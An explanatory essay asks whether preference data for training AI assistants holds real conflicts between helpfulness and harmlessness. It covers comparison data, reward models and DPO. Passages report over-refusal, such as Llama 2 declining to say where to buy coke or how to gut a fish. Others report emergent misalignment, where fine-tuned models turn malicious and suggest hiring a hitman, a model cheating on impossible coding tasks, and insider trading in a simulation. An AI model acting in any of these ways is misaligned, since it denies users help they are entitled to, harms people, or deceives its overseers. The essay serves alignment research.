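# Does the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness show that preference data contains value conflicts?

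## What a preference comparison records and what counts as a value conflict

Preference training is a late stage in making AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large set of documents, which gives the model wide knowledge but leaves its manner of answering hard to control. The developer then adjusts the model using comparisons, in which a person or another AI model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most developers want an assistant that helps its users and does no harm, but researchers have often found that training for one interferes with training for the other. Some people conclude that the comparisons must contain many conflicts between good traits. Others think that good traits favor the same answer in most comparisons, so a model could learn something like general goodness quite easily.

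### Collecting a comparison

Each item in this data is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gathered such pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each of its turns, picked one of two possible replies before continuing. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. On a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the rejected one. Workers could also mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight. Each remaining pair therefore records only which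 reply ranked higher on the one trait its task tested. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, confirms that the two kinds of data were collected separately and that the meaning of a label depended on the worker's task.

OpenAI collected comparisons differently for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. Many teams now do without human annotators. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method, reports that they often use AI feedback instead, and that in fields such as mathematics a developer can build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also cautions that a "chosen"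 answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

A developer can use the pairs to fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model.) The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

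A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P(A ≻ B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Each answer gets one score, whatever mix of traits the annotators considered.

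Developers can then use the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

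Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, reads a score off the assistant itself:

r(A) = β · log(p(A) / p₀(A))

Here p(A) is the probability that the assistant in training gives answer A, p₀(A) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to that copy. Substituting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train on the pairs directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the assistant's implied scores order the pair wrongly. A pair that the assistant already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. The method is still a standard starting point. For example, *Objective-Conditioned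 Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on both DPO and the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The names of the traits come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a well-behaved assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt to do the task or answer the question, "as long as this isn't harmful". An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of uncertainty and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids being offensive or discriminatory, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

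Annotators worked from looser or different wordings. Anthropic's researchers mostly left "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuition, but told them that lying isn't helpful, which makes honesty part of helpfulness. OpenAI's instructions defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. They replaced honesty with truthfulness, since nobody could compare a model's statements with its beliefs, and defined harm broadly enough to include damage to property, the environment and institutions. OpenAI also gave labellers a rule for trade-offs, which changed during the project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same two answers could therefore have received opposite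 labels at the two stages. In data like this, the instructions may have settled a clash between traits, and the resulting label would look like any other.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes a third approach, using dual labels: annotators ranked the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They judged helpfulness without regard to harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine rank as very helpful and extremely harmful. Under Askell and colleagues' definition, those instructions are not helpful at all. Much of the dispute over value conflicts depends on this choice of definition, because many conflicts disappear if harmful help doesn't count as helpful.

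Three other terms recur in this literature. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) defines red-teaming as probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. The resulting conversations are red-teaming data. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only in part. Over-refusal, which *XSTest* calls exaggerated safety, is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The paper's best-known example is the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?", to which a 2023 version of Meta's Llama 2 responded with a warning about illegal drugs. In a case like this one, refusing makes the model less helpful without protecting anyone.

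### Agreement, conflict and neutral pairs

Suppose a user asks for a chicken soup recipe. One answer gives clear steps and cooks the chicken through, while the other is muddled and leaves the meat half raw. This is an agreement pair, meaning that the same answer is both more helpful and safer.

Suppose the user asks for a private person's home address. One answer gives it, and the other declines and suggests writing to the person through a mutual acquaintance. If helpfulness means doing what the user asked, these answers form a conflict pair, because the first is more helpful and the second is more harmless.

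A neutral pair is one whose answers are equally helpful, equally harmless, or both. For example, if the prompt is "What is 17 + 26?" and the answers are 43 and 42, then 43 is more helpful, but the two answers are equally harmless.

Researchers who work with several traits at once use stricter definitions. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give every pair one label per trait, +1 or −1 according to which answer is better, and call the pair a conflict if any two labels differ. Vu and colleagues score both answers on each trait and look for score differences with opposite signs. An either-or label can't record that two answers are equal on a trait. An annotator who must say whether 43 or 42 is less harmful can only guess, and half of such guesses would be counted as conflicts.

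Ordinary disagreement causes a similar confusion. Two people may differ over which of two recipes is more helpful, but this is label noise and involves no second trait. Such noise is common. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and about 67% of safety judgments, but on only about 62% of overall preferences. Differences in how people weigh the traits would explain the drop, but all three rates are close enough to the 50% expected by chance that noise alone could produce many apparent conflicts.

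How a conflict pair affects training depends on its labels. If the pair has a single label, the model learns whichever resolution the annotator reached. If it has one label per trait, the two labels push the model in opposite directions. Li and colleagues write the two training losses as exact negatives of each other, which is a little too strong. With DPO, the strength of each push changes during training, and the two balance at a definite point. When both traits carry equal weight, that point is an implied preference of 50% for each answer. With weights of 70 and 30, it is 70% for the answer favored by the more heavily weighted trait. The two labels therefore train the model toward a compromise that it can reach.

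### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim with the most evidence is that training a model for either helpfulness or harmlessness makes it worse at the other. This is a tension between objectives, and it describes the finished model. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports two methods that scored above 94% on safety after training on mixed preference data but no higher than 71% on helpfulness. The paper's own method reached about 97% on safety and 79% on helpfulness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found almost no trade-off, and attributed this to a partial overlap between the changes each kind of training makes to a model. Because the trade-off varies this much with the training method, it is weak evidence about value conflicts in the preference pairs.

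A different claim is that two datasets reward opposite features, meaning that some property of answers, such as length or willingness to comply, is common among the chosen answers in one and among the rejected answers in the other. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data fit this description, since reward models trained on either half alone did worse than chance on the other.

The claim that matters for value conflicts is the narrower one that a single pair of answers sets two traits against each other. Testing it requires two judgments of the same pair, one for each trait. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses two reward models and counts how often they rank the same two answers in the same order. On dialogue, the reward models disagreed systematically, and improving one objective usually made the other worse. Conflict within pairs and a trade-off in the finished model occurred together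 there, but a toy dataset of four pairs shows that they don't have to.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Trait judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I get wine out of a carpet? | A cleaning method | "I can't help with that." | Helpfulness |
| 2 | What should I call my grey cat? | Five names | "I can't help with that." | Helpfulness |
| 3 | How do I break into my neighbour's shed? | "I can't help with that." | A method for forcing the lock | Harmlessness |
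| 4 | Why is everyone in the next town so stupid? | "I can't help with that." | A page of insults | Harmlessness |

Suppose a reward model has one fitted parameter, w, and scores answers as r = w · d, where d is 1 for an answer that complies and 0 for one that declines. Fitting it to the helpfulness pairs pushes w up. At w = 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 88% in pairs 1 and 2 but 12% in pairs 3 and 4, so the model gets both harmlessness pairs wrong. Fitting it to all four pairs gives w = 0, which scores complying and declining equally. The two halves of the dataset reward opposite features, but no pair records a conflict because each pair has only one judgment.

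The four labels conflict only for a reward model that scores answers without using the prompt. If h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, a model with the reward r = 2d − 4dh fits all four. Complying then scores 2 on the harmless prompts and −2 on the harmful ones, declining always scores 0, and the model gives every chosen answer an 88% probability of being preferred.

A dataset can contain conflicts that its labels don't record. If annotators supplied the missing labels, pairs 1 and 2 would be neutral, since neither answer hurts anyone. Pair 4 would probably be neutral too, because a page of insults is about as useless as a refusal. Pair 3 depends on the definition of helpfulness. Annotators following the BeaverTails rule would call the lock-forcing method more helpful, which would create a conflict pair, but annotators following Askell and colleagues would not. So the two datasets,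 which look like complete opposites, contain at most one conflict pair.

The next questions are how many of the comparisons used to train a model are conflict pairs, and whether the number matters. Counting them requires dual labels, which only some public datasets have. Neither a low nor a high count would settle the argument. Even if conflict pairs are rare, training changes a model most on the pairs it orders wrongly, and a few of those might determine how an assistant behaves wherever the traits clash. If they are common, it is still unclear whether they hurt training. Li and colleagues found that performance on both traits fell as they raised the share of conflict pairs in the training data. But when Vu and colleagues excluded conflict pairs and spent the same labelling budget on other pairs, the average reward dropped in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tested.

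## Three readings of the tension

The number of value conflicts in preference data matters mainly because of a hopeful argument about how models learn. The argument assumes that good traits go together in human writing, and that most training cases reward several of them at once. It also assumes that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, tends to shift the model's whole character, even if the data covers a single task. If so, a model should easily learn to be good, because it has already learned that good traits go together and most training cases reinforce that pattern.

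The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the argument most bluntly in *The Evil Vector*. He wrote that alignment researchers had explained over and over why nobody could simply tell an intelligent machine to act good, yet that strategy now seemed to work, at least for current models. He pictured a slider inside the model that a developer can drag toward good or evil.

### How human writing ties traits together

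Predicting what someone will say next is easier with some idea of what kind of person is speaking, so a model that learns to predict text learns to imitate many characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes later training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. A programmer who secretly leaves a security hole in a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

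Vocabulary may strengthen the link. The blogger Zvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Ben Hoffman's observation that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for code as for conduct. To look for the link in text, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that cause misbehaviour in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the passages most closely connected with those features. The search kept returning stories about villains and domination.

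This evidence concerns vice, and virtue may be less uniform. Villains in fiction tend to be bad in every way. Good characters differ more, including in how they respond to risky requests. A librarian who finds any book a reader wants and a pharmacist who turns a customer away can both be admirable. A model could therefore learn from human writing that cruelty and dishonesty tend to occur together without learning whether a good assistant is more like the librarian or the pharmacist.

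### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that fine-tuning can shift a model's whole character comes from a coding experiment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. One answer copied a file as the user had asked, then gave everyone permission to change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When a user complained about a husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker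 models.

In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depended on the intent the answers implied. It also appeared in a model without any assistant training, so it can't be just a reversal of lessons from safety training.

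Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on the bad advice. They turned these up and down and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Turning up the strongest of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this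 component responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to preference training, because the model receives a score rather than bad text to copy. A score carries little information, so the researchers inferred that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. When people had written the wrong answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

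Other results suggest that a single scale from good to evil is too simple. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Its misalignment score was 7%, all from a few narrow areas. Willingness to help with a harmful request is therefore at least partly separate from general malice, and preference data could make a model more or less likely to refuse without changing its character much.

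### Training a model towards good

The argument depends on the effect also working in the good direction, and the evidence for that is still preliminary. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code on secure code, and its misalignment fell to zero after only 120 examples. But this model had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, and returning it to that earlier state may be much easier than making a model good in the first place.

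In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only to be helpful, with no safety training. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half were good responses to harmful requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed examples that also belonged to certain other categories so that they could test the model on those. The resulting models were significantly safer than the original across a broad benchmark, including in the filtered-out categories.

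The benchmark consists of harmful requests, so refusing too readily would not lower a model's score. The improvement could therefore reflect a broader habit of refusing as well as a better character. Another result suggests that there is more than one good character to learn. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safe answers in four versions, following a consequentialist, a Kantian, a virtue-based and a subservient code of conduct. All four made the model safer in general, but each model also took on the moral outlook of its code, and the four differed in how well their training carried over to new cases. The version that did best on familiar kinds of request was not always the one that did best on unfamiliar ones. The outline of good behavior may be easy to learn, but it leaves open questions on which Kantians and consequentialists disagree, such as when to put a rule above a person's needs.

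### Doubts about a single character

Several researchers doubt that fine-tuning switches a model from one general character to another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they instructed an ordinary model to act evil, distance had no consistent effect. If fine-tuning had given the model a generally evil character, it should have behaved more like the instructed model.

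They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, which reduced the resulting misalignment by about half on average. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, for example, made the misalignment much weaker. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

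Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, question how common the effect is. They found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training sooner. Betley and colleagues had studied one model's training step by step and doubted that early stopping would be a simple solution.

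There is good evidence on the other side. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad data engage the same small part of a model's internal activity, and that this part exists before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause remains contested, and that training on insecure code tends to produce controlling and intrusive behaviour, while training on bad advice produces harmful recommendations.

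These findings are compatible if models have a shared representation of bad character and fine-tuning activates it more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. That would limit what a few hundred examples of good behaviour could achieve, but it would matter less for preference training, which usually covers a wide range of prompts in the chat format users see.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

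Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept much of the evidence but reject the hopeful conclusion. In a first reaction quoted by Zvi, Yudkowsky called emergent misalignment possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that good things were "successfully getting tangled up with each other" inside the model. He expected this to let people push AI further before it turned on them, but not to change the final outcome.

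The two give their reasons in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on their book's website. They doubt that the "goodness" direction in a model is real goodness. Human values are complicated, and many things that usually accompany goodness sometimes differ from it sharply. The direction might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. A superintelligence that pushed hard in that direction would then reach a bad outcome. They also argue that having a concept of goodness is different from being motivated by it. Light tuning can make a model profess either virtue or vice, and nobody knows how to build an AI that robustly pursues one chosen concept. Aaronson similarly worries that models have learned only to play good and evil characters.

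Most of this reply concerns machines far more capable than those in the experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the result may make weaker AIs more useful. But their doubt about the direction itself also applies to current assistants. They cite an example from *XSTest* as evidence that models handle trade-offs badly. In it, Llama 2 refuses to explain how to gut a fish, calling it unethical. If a model's idea of goodness includes declining anything that sounds unpleasant, training it to be "good" in that sense will make it less helpful. The example doesn't show whether the model learned this mistake from human writing or from the comparisons used to train it.

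### What the argument still needs

The emergent misalignment experiment trained models on secretly insecure code, which is unhelpful, dishonest and harmful, so every example favoured the bad side of all three traits. The experiment shows what a model learns when traits agree, but it didn't test what a model learns when they conflict. It also didn't measure how often traits agree in preference data, so it provides no evidence that most training cases reward several good traits at once.

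Suppose that in 95 of every 100 pairs, one answer is better on either helpfulness or harmlessness and at least as good on the other. A model that prefers whichever answer is better overall will get all 95 right without any rule for weighing the two traits. Only the other five pairs, where the traits conflict, contain information about that rule. If 40 of every 100 pairs were conflicts, the same preference would leave much of the data unexplained. Researchers who have studied the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness interpret it in three ways, which imply very different proportions of conflict pairs.

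### The values themselves conflict

On one view, the comparisons contain real value conflicts, and enough of them to affect training. Some requests, such as one for a stranger's home address, set a user's wishes against another person's interests. Others set the needs of different possible users against each other. A worried parent and someone planning self-harm could use exactly the same words to ask what dose of a common medicine is fatal, so an answer that serves one of them well may fail the other. Even careful annotators with better instructions would have to sacrifice something in these cases.

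*Safe RLHF* rests on this view. It treats the tension as inherent and trains two models, one that scores an answer's helpfulness (R) and one that scores its harm (C). The assistant then learns to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. In practice, training maximises

R − λC

where λ is a weight that rises while harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the most helpful answers were always harmless, the limit would cost nothing and λ could fall to zero. The method is therefore worth its extra complexity only if the two traits often come apart. Research on reward consistency starts from the same diagnosis but changes the data, keeping pairs whose chosen answer is better on every objective. That remedy assumes that such pairs are plentiful, so even researchers who consider conflict serious may expect a good deal of agreement.

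If this view is right, careful annotators who compare the same two answers on both traits should often judge one more helpful and the other more harmless, and do so more often than label noise can explain. Most of these conflicts should remain even with clearer instructions. A larger model might do better on both traits, but there would still be a trade-off, and the developer would have to choose how to weigh them.

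### Conflicts are few and easy to recognise

Others think that the conflict is confined to a small, recognisable group of prompts. Most people ask an assistant for recipes, computer code or help with a letter, and a better answer rarely hurts anyone. Dangerous requests can usually be recognised by their wording. A capable model can therefore learn to help with ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones, as the reward model that took the prompt into account did in the toy carpet and shed example. Bai and colleagues' results give this view some support, since their larger reward models lost less from training on both kinds of data together. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, its description of the character and conduct it wants from its models, also says that most interactions involve no such conflict.

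The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* offers a more optimistic version. It argues that models learn what is good and bad from human writing, that later training quickly pushes them towards the good, and that many apparent failures are cases where nobody has told the model how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Its main example is an experiment in which a model acts as a stock trader and receives an inside tip. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Explicit instructions don't always work so well. A commenter pointed to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt told it to report the problem instead.

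If this view is right, conflict pairs should cluster around certain kinds of prompt, and the prompt alone should usually show whether helpfulness or harmlessness should take priority. The tension should also shrink as models grow, even if the data stays the same. The remaining errors should mostly come from misreading the prompt, as when a model refuses to say where to buy a can of coke. The question about the fatal dose is harder to explain, because the prompt doesn't show who is asking, however well the model reads it, so the view depends on such cases being rare.

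### Data collection created much of the conflict

A third group of researchers blames the tension on how developers gathered the comparisons. Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, who audited Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, criticise its conception of harmlessness and the quality of its examples. Because crowdworkers judged the two traits in separate tasks, the labels don't record how anyone weighed one against the other. In the conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the less harmful reply was often a refusal, so a model could easily learn to equate safety with refusing. The tension would then partly reflect the difference between the two tasks. Definitions can add to it. For example, the *BeaverTails* rule for judging helpfulness is to ignore harm.

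If the way the data is collected causes the tension, many apparent conflicts should disappear when annotators judge both traits, sensibly defined, on the same answers. The size of the tension should also vary widely between datasets. And a developer should be able to reduce it without a larger model or a new algorithm, for example by telling annotators to prefer a reply that explains its objection and offers safe help over a bare refusal. Data collection can explain much of the tension but not all of it, because even the best procedure would leave some conflicts, such as the one over the stranger's address.

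### Where the readings part

The disagreement concerns where the conflicts come from, how common they are and what they do to a model.

| Reading | Origin of the conflicts | Frequency | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values themselves conflict | People's interests really differ | A substantial share of pairs | A lasting trade-off that developers must settle by choosing weights |
| Conflicts are few and recognisable | A small group of risky requests | Rare overall, common within that group | Little lasting cost once a model can tell the cases apart |
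| Data collection created much of the conflict | Separate tasks, narrow definitions and poor examples | Common in some datasets, much rarer after relabelling | Bad habits, such as refusing too often, that better data can correct |

A developer could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Collecting helpfulness and harmlessness judgments on the same answers would show how common the conflicts are. Training larger models on the same data would show whether better recognition of danger solves the problem, and giving annotators new instructions while keeping the model the same would show how much the annotation procedure contributes. The explanations can also all be true at once, since a dataset may contain a few real dilemmas, many recognisable dangers and a large number of careless labels.

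The three readings have different consequences for the hope that goodness is easy to learn. If real conflicts are common, the premise that most training cases reward several good traits at once is doubtful. If they are few and recognisable, the premise survives, but a good character isn't enough, because the model also has to judge which requests are dangerous. Faulty data collection is a harder problem for the argument, because good traits might agree almost everywhere in life but conflict in the comparisons the model learns from.

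## What reward models trained on helpful and harmless data show

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained on only the helpful or only the harmless half of Anthropic's data did far worse than chance on the other half. Much of the case for frequent value conflicts goes back to this result. Researchers still use the dataset heavily. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and over 500 public reward models trained on it in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*.

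### The mixing experiment

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, with a better assistant at each stage.

| Stage | What wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had just read examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | A similar model, with a reward model picking the best of several drafts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
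| Online | Assistants trained by reinforcement learning and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Helpfulness makes up 118,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, and nearly all the red-teaming comparisons come from the weakest assistant.

For the mixing experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of red-teaming data from zero to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated this with models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The below-chance results came from models trained on only one kind of data, and the researchers took these results as evidence that the two objectives are partly opposed.

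The mixtures between those extremes look much less like a conflict. The larger models' average accuracy rose steeply once the data included some of each kind, then stayed almost flat across a wide range of proportions. Smaller models' accuracy peaked more clearly near the middle and fell more on either side. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a case that fits this pattern. Meta trained a safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and it matched 55.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, which is poor but above chance.

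If the two sets of labels contradicted each other, a model could only get better at one by getting worse at the other. The flat stretch shows that one large model can fit both sets about as well as the noise in them allows. The pairs could still contain value conflicts, because a single label per pair can't record them.

### What below-chance accuracy measures

A reward model's accuracy can fall far below 50% only if it consistently scores the answers that annotators rejected higher than the ones they chose. If a model trained on helpfulness matches the harmlessness label in a fraction *a* of red-teaming pairs, it gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator considered more harmful in the remaining 1 − *a*.

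Bai and colleagues graph their result without stating the percentages, but *Llama 2* gives comparable figures for SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that predicts which answer people will find more helpful. SteamSHP-XL matched 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 34.2% of the harmlessness labels. In the other 65.8% of the red-teaming pairs, it preferred the more harmful answer.

This seems to imply that about two thirds of the red-teaming pairs are conflict pairs. The true share could be higher or lower, because the model doesn't always identify the more helpful answer and some pairs are neutral.

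Suppose for the moment that there are no neutral pairs and that the model's mistakes are random. Let c be the true share of conflict pairs and q the probability that the model correctly picks the more helpful answer. The model goes against the harmlessness label when it judges a conflict pair correctly or an agreement pair wrongly, so

1 − a = cq + (1 − c)(1 − q)

and therefore

c = (q − a) / (2q − 1)

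If the judge of helpfulness were perfect (q = 1), a = 0.342 would mean that 66% of the pairs are conflicts. The estimate rises to 76% if q is 0.8, and to 97% if q is 0.668, which is SteamSHP-XL's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The judge's random mistakes make conflicts look less common than they are, so correcting for them raises the estimate.

But the mistakes are probably not random. A model trained on requests for recipes and letters learns that answers which do the task are usually better than refusals, and it is likely to score answers to dangerous or abusive requests the same way. In the earlier pair about the people of the next town, for example, it would score the page of insults above the refusal, although the pair is neutral. On a thousand pairs like this, the model's accuracy would be zero and the apparent conflict rate would be 100%, even though none of the pairs contains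 a conflict.

The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the model's helpfulness scores on red-teaming prompts, which are unlike its training prompts. Checking those scores would require people to label the red-teaming pairs for helpfulness, and those labels would make the model's estimate unnecessary.

The result in the other direction is even weaker evidence of a value conflict. A model trained only on red-teaming data learns to favour refusals, and it may keep favouring them on ordinary prompts, where refusing prevents no harm.

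An experiment in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) comes close to testing this explanation. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of Anthropic's data by the opposite standard, so that the harmlessness labels covered ordinary prompts as well as red-teaming ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the harmlessness labels alone. It matched 49.5% of the human labels on Anthropic's helpfulness test, almost exactly chance. If harmlessness opposed helpfulness on ordinary prompts, the score should have stayed well below 50%.

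The comparison with the 2022 result is indirect because the models and half the labels are different. GPT-3.5's instructions also listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" answers as examples of harm, which would make the two standards agree more often. Still, if most ordinary pairs are neutral on harm and their labels are close to guesses, we would expect a score at chance.

### Recognising the kind of prompt

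Bai and colleagues suggested that their models trained on both kinds of data might first identify which kind a prompt came from and then score the answers by the matching standard. This would explain why larger models handled the mixture better, since they should be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

A second experiment supports the idea. The researchers multiplied the training loss on harmlessness comparisons by a weight, λ, and left the loss on helpfulness comparisons unchanged:

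total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. The small drop suggests that the larger model applied each standard to the prompts that called for it, like the reward model that took the prompt into account in the carpet and shed example.

The two kinds of prompt are easy to separate. The same study also measured how far a prompt's representation inside a model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best version of this method ranked a random red-teaming prompt as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. Even the smallest model reached 86% with ten examples, so small models seem to contain much of the information needed to tell the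 prompts apart. Their difficulty may lie partly in using it to score answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* reports more direct evidence that Bai and colleagues guessed correctly. Reward models trained on Anthropic's original mixture scored answers to harmful prompts by harmlessness and answers to harmless prompts by helpfulness. The researchers then relabelled the data to prevent this. After the relabelling, a model trained on both kinds of label did worse on the helpfulness test than one trained on helpfulness labels alone (68.2% compared with 72.6%).

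The same models then compared safe and unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. The helpfulness-only model preferred the unsafe answer in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness-only model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. When it isn't clear from the prompt which standard applies, a model with a single score averages the two, which is dangerous for some requests.

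Meta dealt with the problem by making the classification step explicit. According to *Llama 2*, a single reward model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer, so the company trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety model's score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. The gain from specialising was fairly small. Meta's helpfulness model, trained on a broad mixture that included safety data, matched 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 71.0% of its harmlessness labels. The safety model did only 3.7 points better on harmlessness.

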